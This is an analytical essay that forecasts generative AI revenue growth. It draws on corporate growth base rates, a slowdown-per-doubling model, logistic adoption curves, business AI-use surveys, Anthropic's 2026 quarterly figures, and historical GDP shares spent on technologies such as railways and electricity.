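Four companies went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in annual revenue in three years: the vaccine maker Moderna during the pandemic, Cheniere Energy during the US natural gas boom, Uber, and Google. Of these, only Google went on to reach $100 billion. OpenAI's rise to $10 billion was therefore very fast but not unique. OpenAI was growing about 3x a year when it reached $10 billion, whereas Google had been growing 2x a year.

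The next tenfold rise has taken much longer. Epoch AI found seven US companies that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within about a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median annual growth multiple was 1.3x. The only standout outside the US was ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which took five years.

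At the time, OpenAI was projecting revenue of $100 billion in 2028, three years after it passed $10 billion. Epoch AI found no precedent for growth that fast and thought OpenAI would probably fall short. The projection had revenue growing 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. Revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 would be 2.7x what OpenAI booked in 2025, above the projected 2.3x, and the company now expects to pass $100 billion a year early.

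Epoch AI also looked for companies that more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a base above $10 billion, and found three. Two of them were Gilead Sciences, which grew from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 because of a hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere, which grew from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies flattened and then fell over the next two years.

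Nvidia doubled its annual revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion. The next year its revenue grew by roughly two-thirds, to $215 billion by the investor Tunguz's figure. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, growth had climbed back to 103% a year. Nvidia is the only large company known to have sustained anything like the growth that AI forecasts assume, and it grew 2x a year rather than 3x.

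### Larger samples

To judge how rare the growth of a few famous companies was, a forecaster has to compare them with other companies. Mauboussin and colleagues used the 1,000 largest companies in the world by market value in each year from 1950 to 2015, including those that later disappeared, and adjusted their sales for inflation. The full sample has 56,883 one-year growth rates and 49,874 five-year ones. The table gives the share of companies whose sales grew by more than 45% a year.

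| Sales at the start | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| $12–25 billion | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Over $25 billion | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fast growth is rarer among bigger companies and over longer periods. The "more than 45%" category also has a low threshold for this purpose, because tripling sales means growing by 200%.

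Mauboussin and colleagues tried the method on Tesla. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to grow sales by 50% a year for a decade from about $6 billion. No company of that size had managed even 35%. Tesla went on to become one of the two fastest US companies to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales, but this took seven years, a rate of only 39% a year. Rejecting the target because of the base rate would have been right, though the base rate would have given little reason to expect Tesla to do so well.

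*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) reports similar results for US companies from 1951 to 1998, with about 2,900 companies in an average year. Among large companies, the top 10% increased their sales by at least 16.3% a year over ten years, and the top 2% by at least 22%. These figures are for sales per share with dividends reinvested, and reinvesting dividends adds a couple of percentage points to a typical company's growth rate.

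*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares OpenAI's projected revenue growth with the growth of US public companies. OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, which requires growth of 108% a year. The comparison covers 18,897 five-year periods at 2,229 companies that started with $2–5 billion in sales, and none grew that fast. Average growth was 7% a year with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, so the projection is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. The paper notes that this figure exaggerates the improbability, because very high growth is more common than a normal distribution implies.

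They then repeated the comparison starting from 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion. Reaching the projected $200 billion in 2030 would require growth of 72.7% a year. Again, no company had grown that fast in a sample of more than 16,400 periods that started with sales of at least $6.5 billion. After OpenAI's growth in 2026, reaching $200 billion in 2030 would take about 55% a year for four years, which is still faster than almost anything in the samples.

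### The mathematics of slowing

According to these studies, growth of 3x a year won't last, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly it slows. A convenient measure is the slowdown per doubling, `d`, which is the percentage by which the growth rate falls each time revenue doubles.

Suppose growth starts at a continuous rate `g0`. For revenue that triples in a year, `g0` is ln(3), or 1.10. After one doubling the rate is `g0 × (1 − d)`, after two it is `g0 × (1 − d)^2`, and so on. Writing the number of doublings as log2(R/R0) turns this into a smooth curve:

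`growth rate at revenue R = g0 × (R/R0)^(−a)`, where `a = −log2(1 − d)`

Adding up the time that revenue spends at each level between `R0` and the threshold `R*` gives the wait in years:

`t = ((R*/R0)^a − 1) / (a × g0)`

With a 30% slowdown per doubling, `a` is 0.515. If revenue starts at $200 billion and the threshold is $20 trillion, `R*/R0` is 100, and 100^0.515 is about 10.7. The wait is then (10.7 − 1)/(0.515 × 1.10), or about 17 years. The table shows the wait for other slowdowns and thresholds. Its first row uses the constant-growth formula because `a` is zero there.

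| Slowdown per doubling | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 11.5 | 17.1 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 20.8 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 44.6 | 90.1 |

The assumed slowdown has little effect on when revenue reaches $2 trillion. Going from no slowdown to 30% delays that date by less than two years, from late 2028 to the summer of 2030. For $20 trillion, the same change moves the date from 2030 to 2043, and a 50% slowdown moves it into the next century. The effect is larger for $20 trillion because revenue has to double nearly seven times to get there, compared with more than three times for $2 trillion, and each doubling lowers the growth rate again.

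A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by about two years with constant growth, but by thirteen years with a 30% slowdown. A forecaster who expects growth to slow therefore needs a more accurate estimate of the threshold.

### Erdil's 30% path

Erdil considered a 30% slowdown most plausible for AI revenue, but he did not fit that figure to any group of past companies. It falls between a constant growth rate, which has no slowdown, and linear growth, which has a 50% slowdown because adding the same amount of revenue to a company twice the size is half the percentage increase.

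An essay on the site A Smart Bear argues that "exponential" is the wrong word even for the growth of companies like Facebook and Slack, and contrasts exponential curves with quadratic ones. If revenue grows with the square of time, its growth rate falls by 29% each time revenue doubles, which is almost exactly Erdil's figure. His projected path for AI revenue is therefore close to a parabola.

On that path, starting from $200 billion, AI revenue would still be growing 2x a year when it reached about $490 billion, but growth would fall to 1.5x at $1.4 trillion and 1.25x at $4.4 trillion. You and Bye describe a similar slowdown as the natural expectation when AI companies approach the size of today's largest companies. In their account, growth falls from 3x a year to 2x, then to 1.5x, and then to the 1.2–1.3x of mature technology giants.

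The size of the slowdown matters a great deal to the forecast. Erdil says the exact 30% doesn't affect his conclusion, because any slowdown at all would put full automation of remote work decades away, but this is too strong. He starts from Nvidia's revenue of about $100 billion, doubling each year. From there, revenue reaches $20 trillion in about 12 years with a 10% slowdown, 20 years with a 20% slowdown (the same as his median forecast), and 40 years with a 30% slowdown.

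### What software companies suggest

The newsletter Exponential View, using figures from the investment firm ICONIQ, reported that once fast-growing software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. It assumed a similar slowdown for OpenAI because no software company with revenue above $4 billion had been growing that fast.

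The ICONIQ figures describe percentage growth, while the formula uses continuous rates, so the figures are weaker evidence for Erdil's view, or for thinking he was optimistic, than they first appear. The difference between the two measures is large when growth is fast and shrinks as growth slows. If growth of 200% a year falls by a third, to 133% (2.33x), the continuous rate falls by only 23%, from 1.10 to 0.85. If growth falls by half, from 200% to 100%, the continuous rate falls by 37%.

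| ICONIQ's range, from $200 billion at 3x | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth falls by a third per doubling | 3.4 | 14 |
| Percentage growth falls by half per doubling | 5.5 | 52 |
| Continuous rate falls by a third per doubling | 4.4 | 21 |
| Continuous rate falls by half per doubling | 8.2 | 90 |

Mistaking one measure for the other makes the projected date for reaching $20 trillion seven years later at the lower end of the range and almost forty years later at the upper end.

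The companies are also a weak match for the generative AI market. ICONIQ's *Growth & Efficiency* draws on the firm's own portfolio and a selection of public companies, so investors had already picked many of them as winners. A company with $50 million in revenue is a few thousand times smaller than the generative AI market, and its growth may slow because it has run out of customers in one niche or because a larger company copies its product. Stanford's business school lists this kind of competition among the reasons few companies stay on lists of the fastest growing. Another is that very low first-year revenue makes later growth percentages look spectacular. Neither reason applies as strongly to a whole market, where the spending of a customer who switches to a rival still counts toward total revenue.

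OpenAI's 2025 projection implied a gentler slowdown than most of ICONIQ's range. Growth falls from 2.3x to 1.6x over about two doublings, so the continuous growth rate drops by roughly 26% per doubling.

AI's record so far doesn't establish how quickly revenue growth will slow. In the autumn of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about 2.4x–2.9x a year. Compared with growth in 2024, that is a slowdown of about 3% per doubling, but the figure is 14% compared with 2025 and 50% compared with the first eight months of 2026. A forecaster could use these figures to defend any date between 2031 and the next century. An earlier sign of slowing also proved false. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth had dropped from 10x a year to 7x since July 2025 and might already be slowing. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in a single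 quarter.

For a forecast made now, a slowdown of 10–30% seems a reasonable range. The low end is close to what the record since 2025 suggests, and the high end is high enough to include Erdil's path and OpenAI's old projection. With this range, revenue would reach $2 trillion between early 2029 and summer 2030, and $20 trillion between 2032 and 2043.

### Problems with the comparison

Base rates have well-known biases, which don't all run in the same direction. A study of ten-year growth can include only companies that lasted ten years, and on average only 1,265 of Chan and colleagues' 2,900 companies did. They compared companies that survived the full ten years with others that dropped out after the fifth. The survivors' median sales growth in the later years was 10.9% a year, against 8.4% for the others. Leaving out the companies that dropped out therefore makes fast growth look somewhat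 more common than it was, and correcting for this would make AI's growth look even more unusual.

Mergers also inflate the base rate of fast growth, because a company that buys a rival immediately adds the rival's sales to its own. Epoch AI excluded such cases, but Mauboussin and colleagues apparently adjusted only for inflation, so some of the fast growers in their table probably grew through acquisitions.

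Databases of public companies leave out private ones, such as ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic before its listing, and Uber during the three years of growth that put it on Epoch AI's list. If companies tend to grow fastest before they go public, the large samples understate how common such growth is. The understatement can't be large at the sizes that matter here, because private companies with over $10 billion in revenue are few and well known.

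Growth may also have become easier. Six of Epoch AI's seven companies reached $100 billion in the past fifteen years. This is partly because the economy has grown, so $100 billion is now a smaller share of it. Software also reaches customers faster than shops or cars do. But Tunguz notes that the software companies ServiceNow, Shopify and Palo Alto Networks took 18 to 20 years to reach $10 billion, so software alone doesn't explain AI's speed.

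The most serious objection is that AI companies' growth is already outside the historical range. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compares Anthropic with Zoom, whose revenue roughly quadrupled when the pandemic moved meetings online. Anthropic was growing faster, from a far larger base. Even in the most pessimistic row of the slowdown table, a 50% slowdown, AI revenue would grow by an average of 63% a year for the next three years. In Mauboussin and colleagues' data, the share of companies with over $50 billion in sales that grew by even 45% a year for three years rounds to zero.

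Base rates are more useful for estimating how much AI revenue growth will slow with each doubling of revenue, starting from its actual rate, than for predicting the growth rate itself. The median five-year growth of companies above $50 billion was 1.5% a year after inflation, so a forecaster who applied that rate to AI would predict that its revenue will almost stop growing next year. Hardly anyone believes this, and the latest quarters don't support it.

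Nvidia is the best evidence that a large company can grow without slowing down. Its revenue doubled about four times between its first great year and the autumn of 2026, yet its growth rate had barely slowed and was still about 2x a year. But Nvidia isn't an independent case, because its growth comes from selling chips to the AI companies whose revenue is being projected. Oracle isn't independent either. It has forecast that its cloud division will grow by 75% a year for five years, from $10 billion to $166 billion, and Mauboussin and Callahan found no company of that size that had done so. If demand for AI disappoints, OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle will all fall short. A forecaster should therefore count them as one exception to the base rate, or perhaps one and a half.

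### How much one exception should count

Mauboussin and Callahan recommend treating the base rate as a starting belief and revising it as results arrive. The usual tool is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the starting belief by a factor that reflects the new evidence. A starting belief of zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence, so they replace it with a small number such as 3/N or 1/(N + 2), where N is the sample size. With 18,897 periods, these give 0.016% and 0.005%. But many of those periods overlap, because a company can appear again each year. Counting each of the 2,229 companies once gives 0.13% and 0.04%, about eight times higher.

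How far a year of extraordinary growth should raise such a number depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose there are three kinds of company with revenue above $10 billion:

- **Ordinary giants** double their revenue in about one year out of 2,500. This is a rough figure, based on Epoch AI's four doublings and perhaps 10,000 company-years at that size.
- **Companies having a surge**, like Gilead and Cheniere, have an even chance of doubling once but only a 5% chance of doing it again the next year.
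- **Lasting fast growers** have an even chance of doubling every year.

The table shows what a skeptic should believe after seeing a company's revenue double once, and after seeing it double twice in a row. The starting beliefs are illustrative.

| Kind of company | Starting belief | After one doubling | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary giant | 98.9% | 7% | almost 0% |
| Surge | 1% | 85% | 50% |
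| Lasting fast grower | 0.1% | 8% | 50% |

One doubling of revenue almost rules out the possibility that the company is growing like an ordinary giant. It doesn't help distinguish a temporary surge from lasting growth, because a doubling was equally likely in both cases. The skeptic's probability of lasting growth rises 80-fold, but only from 0.1% to 8%. The second doubling changes that probability much more.

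The few real cases are consistent with this. Epoch AI found four doublings, and one of them, Nvidia's, came directly before another. That one-in-four rate is hundreds of times higher than the base rate for ordinary very large companies, though four cases are too few to make the exact number reliable. Chan and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in a far larger sample. Of companies whose sales growth had beaten the median three years running, 22.8% did so for the next three years, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Profits showed no such persistence. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep sales growing by cutting prices, which is another reason to be careful with revenue as a measure of success.

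OpenAI's growth in annual revenue from $13 billion in 2025 to about $35 billion in 2026 is its first doubling from above $10 billion. Anthropic's 2026 growth started below that threshold, from $4.6 billion in 2025. The 2027 accounts will therefore be the first test of whether either company can repeat such growth at this size. If both at least double again, base rates from ordinary large companies should get almost no weight in forecasts for the following year or two.

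Base rates from fast-growing companies would still deserve some weight for the later years of a long forecast, because every kind of growth in the samples slows as companies get larger. However, no company has reached the higher revenue thresholds. AI revenue of $2 trillion would be about three times Walmart's revenue, and several AI companies could plausibly earn that much between them. Revenue of $20 trillion would be nearly thirty times Walmart's, and the only possible comparisons are with whole industries.

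## Adoption curves and the problem of the unseen ceiling

If growth slows by the same percentage with each doubling, revenue still rises forever. Real markets run out of buyers, so new products usually follow an S-curve, with nearly exponential growth at first and then a leveling off at a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

`R(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))`

Here `K` is the ceiling, the yearly revenue that the market approaches but never passes. The early growth rate is `r`, and `t0` is the midpoint, the date when revenue reaches half the ceiling. Differentiating the curve and dividing by revenue gives its growth rate:

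`growth rate = r × (1 − R/K)`

When revenue is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the early rate, so its growth is practically exponential. When revenue reaches half the ceiling, it grows at half the early rate.

### Two ceilings with the same early growth

Suppose two markets each start at $10 billion in annual revenue, which would triple every year if there were no ceiling. The ceiling is $1 trillion in one market and $20 trillion in the other.

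| Years from the start | $1 trillion ceiling | $20 trillion ceiling | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $83 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | $214 billion | $267 billion | $270 billion |
| 4 | $450 billion | $779 billion | $810 billion |
| 5 | $711 billion | $2.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 6 | $880 billion | $5.3 trillion | $7.3 trillion |

The market with the lower ceiling reaches $100 billion only one month after the other. At that point it is growing 2.7x a year and the other is growing 3.0x. AI revenue figures are too rough to show such a difference, since estimates of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth in autumn 2026 range from 2.4x to 2.9x.

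Rearranging the growth formula gives an estimate of the ceiling, where `g` is the growth rate now:

`K = R / (1 − g/r)`

Early on, `g` is nearly equal to `r`, so the denominator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the true ceiling is ten times current revenue, overestimating `g` by 10% gives an estimated ceiling of 100 times current revenue, and underestimating it by 10% gives five times. At the midpoint, where the true ceiling is twice current revenue, the same errors give 2.2 and 1.8 times.

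Estimates of the ceiling on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue depend heavily on the growth rates assumed. That revenue averaged about $120 billion, annualized, between August and October. Taking 2024's growth of 3.1x as the early rate and 2.9x as the current rate gives a ceiling of $2 trillion. Using 2025's growth of 4.7x as the early rate and 2.4x as the current rate lowers the ceiling to $280 billion, about twice the companies' current revenue.

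A mild slowdown so far doesn't rule out a severe one soon. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by only 5% as revenue doubles from a twentieth of the ceiling to a tenth, but by a third as it doubles from a quarter to a half. A forecaster who measures the slowdown early and assumes it stays constant will therefore overestimate later revenue.

A more basic problem with fitting a logistic curve to AI revenue is that the curve's percentage growth rate can only fall, while the two companies' combined growth rate rose in 2025 and again in early 2026.

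### Diffusion, progress and stacked S-curves

AI revenue can grow through diffusion, as more people use the models that already exist, or through progress, as better models become worth paying for. In the logistic formula, diffusion moves revenue towards the ceiling `K`, and progress raises the ceiling. Diffusion slows after a few years, but progress can keep revenue growing as long as models improve in ways that customers will pay for.

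You and Bye suggest that AI's growth may be a series of stacked S-curves, each beginning when models become good enough for a new kind of use. The first curve was the surge in OpenAI's revenue after ChatGPT came out, which had slowed by 2024. The second began in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, when coding agents became reliable enough for programmers to hand them whole tasks.

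This account explains why growth sped up in 2026 and why a ceiling estimated from the first step would have been too low. But it doesn't predict whether or when another step will come. You and Bye suggest that the next one could come from agents that can carry out large projects or from models that automate office work well beyond coding. They leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or whether demand for AI as a whole eventually saturates.

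Long-run revenue growth depends on the size and spacing of the steps. If each step multiplies revenue by `m` and the steps come `s` years apart, the average annual growth multiple is `m^(1/s)`. The first two steps began about three years apart. At that spacing, tenfold steps would give growth of 2.2x a year, while threefold steps would give only 1.4x. Starting from almost $200 billion, the generative AI market needs one more tenfold step to reach $2 trillion and two to reach $20 trillion. These projections are guesses, though, because a forecaster has only one interval to go on and the second step isn't over.

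Forecasters have proposed testing whether AI companies can still more than double their revenue each year once it reaches about $100 billion. Most companies find one successful product and never match it, so growth that fast at that size would suggest that better models keep leading to new successful products. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion in August and has since grown at a pace that would more than double it in a year. This is some support for the stacked-curve account, but it covers only a few months, and neither company has reached $100 billion alone.

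Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers clearly prefer new models, but they would switch to them even if their budgets stayed the same, so the figure doesn't show how much of the spending would have disappeared without the new models.

There is also little sign yet of agents that work around the clock without supervision, which could be another step. Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards, compared its customers' card transactions on each day of the week with their use of AI, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for. If agents were working on their own, weekends should account for a growing share of tokens. But Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that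 Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost identical to Sunday's share of card transactions.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, agents were using five times as many tokens as people by August. Both findings can be true, because a programmer who starts an agent in the morning and checks its work after lunch generates agent traffic during office hours. Most business agents therefore still seem to need an employee to start them, which ties their use to the number of employees and the length of the working day.

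### What surveys of firms show

The share of firms that use AI has grown far more slowly than AI revenue. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The consultancy page Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the results for all US firms with employees as 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 21.8% in late July 2026. Between late December and early August, the share rose from 17.7% to 22.4%, or 1.27-fold, while the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion:

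3.5 ≈ 1.27 (more firms) × 2.8 (more revenue per firm)

The match is rough, because the two companies also sell to consumers and foreign firms, and the survey counts small and large firms equally. Adoption among large firms is higher and has risen faster, but it would have had to more than triple to explain the revenue growth, and it rose far less than that. Most of the growth must have come from heavier use by existing business customers.

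Judging by Anthropic's own figures, its growth also seems to have come mostly from existing customers. Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The company's revenue rose about 13-fold over twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers and the same period, existing customers supplied about two-thirds of the increase. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, but many of those were probably existing customers who had increased their spending.

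Heavier use by an existing customer could still be diffusion. A bank that gives a coding agent to 1,000 programmers instead of 100 is spreading an existing product through its staff, and the Census Bureau counts the bank as one user both times. The data therefore show that growth has come from firms that had already adopted AI, but not how much of it came from better models.

Adoption rates should be compared over time only within one wording of the Census Bureau's question about AI use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function. About 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the first question in September 2025, compared with about 30% to the second by February 2026. In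 October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This change seems to have affected responses much less, since the share of all firms reporting use was 24.6% in the last survey before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

The old series appeared to show a ceiling in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use among large companies had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. But under the broader question, the share of large firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

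Adoption across all firms has recently sped up. The share of firms using AI rose 3.3 percentage points in the six months to mid-May and 4.0 points in the next four and a half months. On a logistic curve, the monthly gain grows until the midpoint, so adoption is probably still short of it, and its ceiling is probably well above today's 25%.

Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* remarked that adoption felt as if it had reached "the top of the S-curve", because few new customers were joining. By September, 55.9% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI. But growth slows near the top of an S-curve, and the monthly gain rose from 0.4 percentage points in August to about 0.6 in September and 1.0 in October. Ramp's sample of over 70,000 US companies also leans towards technology and misses large firms that use other spending systems, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед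 бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Such a sample would approach saturation earlier than the wider economy.

Unlike revenue, the share of firms using AI has a known upper limit. From 25%, it can rise at most fourfold. If the generative AI market grew in proportion, it would reach almost $800 billion. That estimate is probably high, because the remaining firms are unlikely to spend as much as the early adopters. Reaching $2 trillion would also require spending per firm to rise 2.5-fold, and reaching $20 trillion would require it to rise 25-fold.

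AI use within firms has plenty of room to grow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives' hours are a poor guide to how much the heaviest users, such as programmers, use AI, but the findings suggest that AI has reached many firms without yet taking over much of their work.

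### Why Anthropic slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Four explanations are plausible, and each implies something different about the following two quarters.

| Explanation | What should happen over the next two quarters |
|---|---|
| Demand for coding tools is near its ceiling | Growth keeps falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and token use levels off |
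| Anthropic was short of computing power | Revenue jumps as new capacity opens, and prices hold or rise |
| Customers moved to OpenAI | The two companies' growth rates diverge, but their combined growth holds steady |
| The second quarter was exceptional | Growth stays near 47% or recovers towards its 2025 pace of about 70% a quarter |

**Saturation in coding.** Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is close to saturation. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify by department in October, and that their spending was below its summer high. Companies have also begun to limit how much their engineers can spend on AI.

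Token use has not leveled off, however. Ramp customers spent 1.65% more on AI in October than in September, although the average price per token fell 21%, so their token use must have risen by about 29%. Some of that increase may be misleading, because agents reread the same text many times and AI companies charge less for repeated text, which lowers the average price even when list prices stay the same. Even so, falling prices explain the flat spending better than a lack of work for coding agents does. Revenue will still stay flat for as long as prices fall as fast as use grows.

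Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably hurt its profit more than its sales. The company bought extra capacity on short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones, according to Nolan. Few companies would do that without customers waiting. But its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to about $9.8 billion in the third, faster than its revenue, and it cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A company that could not serve its existing demand would have had little reason to cut prices, unless it feared losing customers permanently.

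Anthropic lost some business to OpenAI, but not enough to explain its slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has risen tenfold since early August, while Meta and Microsoft have been steering their staff from Claude towards tools built in-house. Had Anthropic grown another 144%, it would have booked about $11 billion more than it did. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by only $3.3 billion, which would account for about 30% of that shortfall even if all of it had come at Anthropic's expense.

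**An exceptional second quarter.** Hindustan Times notes a short-lived craze earlier in the year for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, which would have inflated spring revenue. The combined figures support this explanation best. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew by 48% in the third quarter, almost exactly their average quarterly pace in 2025 (47%, or 4.7x over the year). On this reading, growth returned to an already very fast trend in the third quarter.

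A seasonal dip is less likely. thezvi mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, but Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September while their spending hardly changed.

### What the autumn figures add

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from news reports that Anthropic's monthly revenue had barely grown between July and September. He published this in mid-October, before Anthropic had released a run rate for the month. The run rate then rose 14% in October. If revenue keeps growing 14% a month, Anthropic will book about $23 billion in the fourth quarter, 37% more than in the third. If it stays at October's level, the increase will be about 20%.

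OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, which would bring in $12.5 billion for the quarter. The two companies' combined revenue would then grow by 22–32%, well below the third quarter's 48%. An unusual spring cannot explain a second slowdown in a row. Customers switching between the two companies cannot explain it either, because switching would leave the total roughly unchanged. Saturation, falling prices and losses to other suppliers all remain possible explanations.

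Ramp's figures don't reliably show which of them it is. They show Anthropic's token revenue rising 0.5% in October, while the company's own run rate rose 14%. Anthropic makes almost half its sales through cloud platforms and has many customers too large to use Ramp, so its growth may have come from buyers outside Ramp's data. Ramp's latest weekly data are also stronger, with token spending in the week to 15 November up 12% from a month earlier, according to Freedom Bunker.

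The fourth-quarter accounts should narrow the possibilities. If Anthropic books more than $25 billion, it will have kept up its third-quarter growth rate, and saturation will look unlikely. A result near $20 billion would mean revenue had stopped growing after October. The first quarter of 2027 would then matter even more, because two flat quarters with rising token use would suggest that customers are getting more from AI without paying more for it.

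## Spending on earlier general-purpose technologies

AI's record so far can't show where its revenue will level off, but several earlier technologies have been through most of their growth. The closest comparisons are general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing, which spread through most of the economy. Where economists have good figures, buyers never spent much more than about 8% of GDP on any one of these technologies, and they usually spent less than 3%.

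### Three ways to measure a technology's share

Published figures for a technology's share of GDP differ in whether they count gross receipts, value added or profits. British railways' gross receipts, meaning everything that passengers and shippers paid, averaged 6% of GDP between 1870 and 1910, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Their profits were 2.7% of GDP, and their value added, which includes wages as well as profits, was between the two.

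Britain built its main railway lines so quickly that by 1855 railway capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP, although receipts had averaged only 1% of GDP from 1830 to 1850. Investment then fell well below revenue. In 1857, British railways took in £24 million and invested £10 million, according to Odlyzko's *Trying to understand the nature of the evolving ICT world*.

AI revenue is what customers pay, so gross receipts are the right comparison. The table uses the closest available measure for each technology. The electricity figures come from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, and the internet figures come from Erdil.

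| Technology | Share of GDP | What the share counts | Years after first sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Britain | 6% (1870–1910) | Payments by passengers and shippers | 40–80 | Crafts, on steam |
| Stationary steam engines, Britain | 1.9% (about 1910) | Users' yearly costs, including coal and labor | about 140, from Watt's patent | calculated from Crafts, on steam |
| Electricity, US | 0.9% (1899–1929) | Utilities' output | 17–47 | Crafts, on electricity |
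| Electrical machinery, US | 0.8% (1899–1929) | Manufacturers' output | 17–47 | Crafts, on electricity |
| Computers, software and telecom equipment, US | 2.5% (1996–2001) | Producers' output, as a share of business output | about 50 | Crafts, on steam |
| Telecommunications, world | about 2.5% (about 2017) | Revenue | about 140, from the telephone | Odlyzko |
| Internet companies, world | 2.4% (2000), under 8.5% (2025) | Revenue, with unclear coverage | 10 and 35 | Erdil |

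Only the railway figure clearly covers a peak. Electricity's share probably rose further after 1929, because Americans kept electrifying their homes, and the computing series ends in 2001.

The estimate of £39 million a year for steam engines is 9.66 million horsepower multiplied by a yearly cost of about £4 per horsepower. Crafts took that cost from textile mills near cheap coal, so the true total was probably somewhat higher. Adding the £39 million to the railways' receipts brings Britain's spending on steam to about 8% of GDP.

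Computing's share also depends on what a forecaster counts. The 2.5% covers equipment and software produced in a year, but businesses also use what they bought in earlier years. Crafts estimates that all the equipment and software in use earned 6.3% of business income, which is roughly what businesses would have paid to rent it. AI customers mostly rent, so 6.3% is probably the fairer comparison.

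Most of these figures are shares of GDP in the country that led in using the technology, whereas generative AI's 0.17% is a share of world GDP. If the United States accounts for half of AI revenue, as Erdil's critic assumed, Americans spend about 0.3% of their GDP on generative AI. That is still only about a third of the share they spent on electricity a century ago.

### Dates for the historical shares

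The next table converts these shares into yearly AI revenue. It starts from $200 billion in August 2026 and holds world GDP constant at $118 trillion. The last column uses Erdil's 30% slowdown per doubling.

| Share of world GDP | Yearly revenue | Years at 3x growth | Date at 3x growth | Years with a 30% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 1.6 | spring 2028 | 2.6 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 2.2 | late 2028 | 4.5 |
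| 4% | $4.7 trillion | 2.9 | mid-2029 | 7.2 |
| 8% | $9.5 trillion | 3.5 | early 2030 | 11.1 |

No earlier technology in the first table moved through this range nearly as fast as AI would at 3x annual growth. British railways rose from an average of 1% of GDP in 1830–50 to 6% in 1870–1910, which took about half a century measured between the midpoints of the two periods. AI would go from 1% to 6% in about 20 months.

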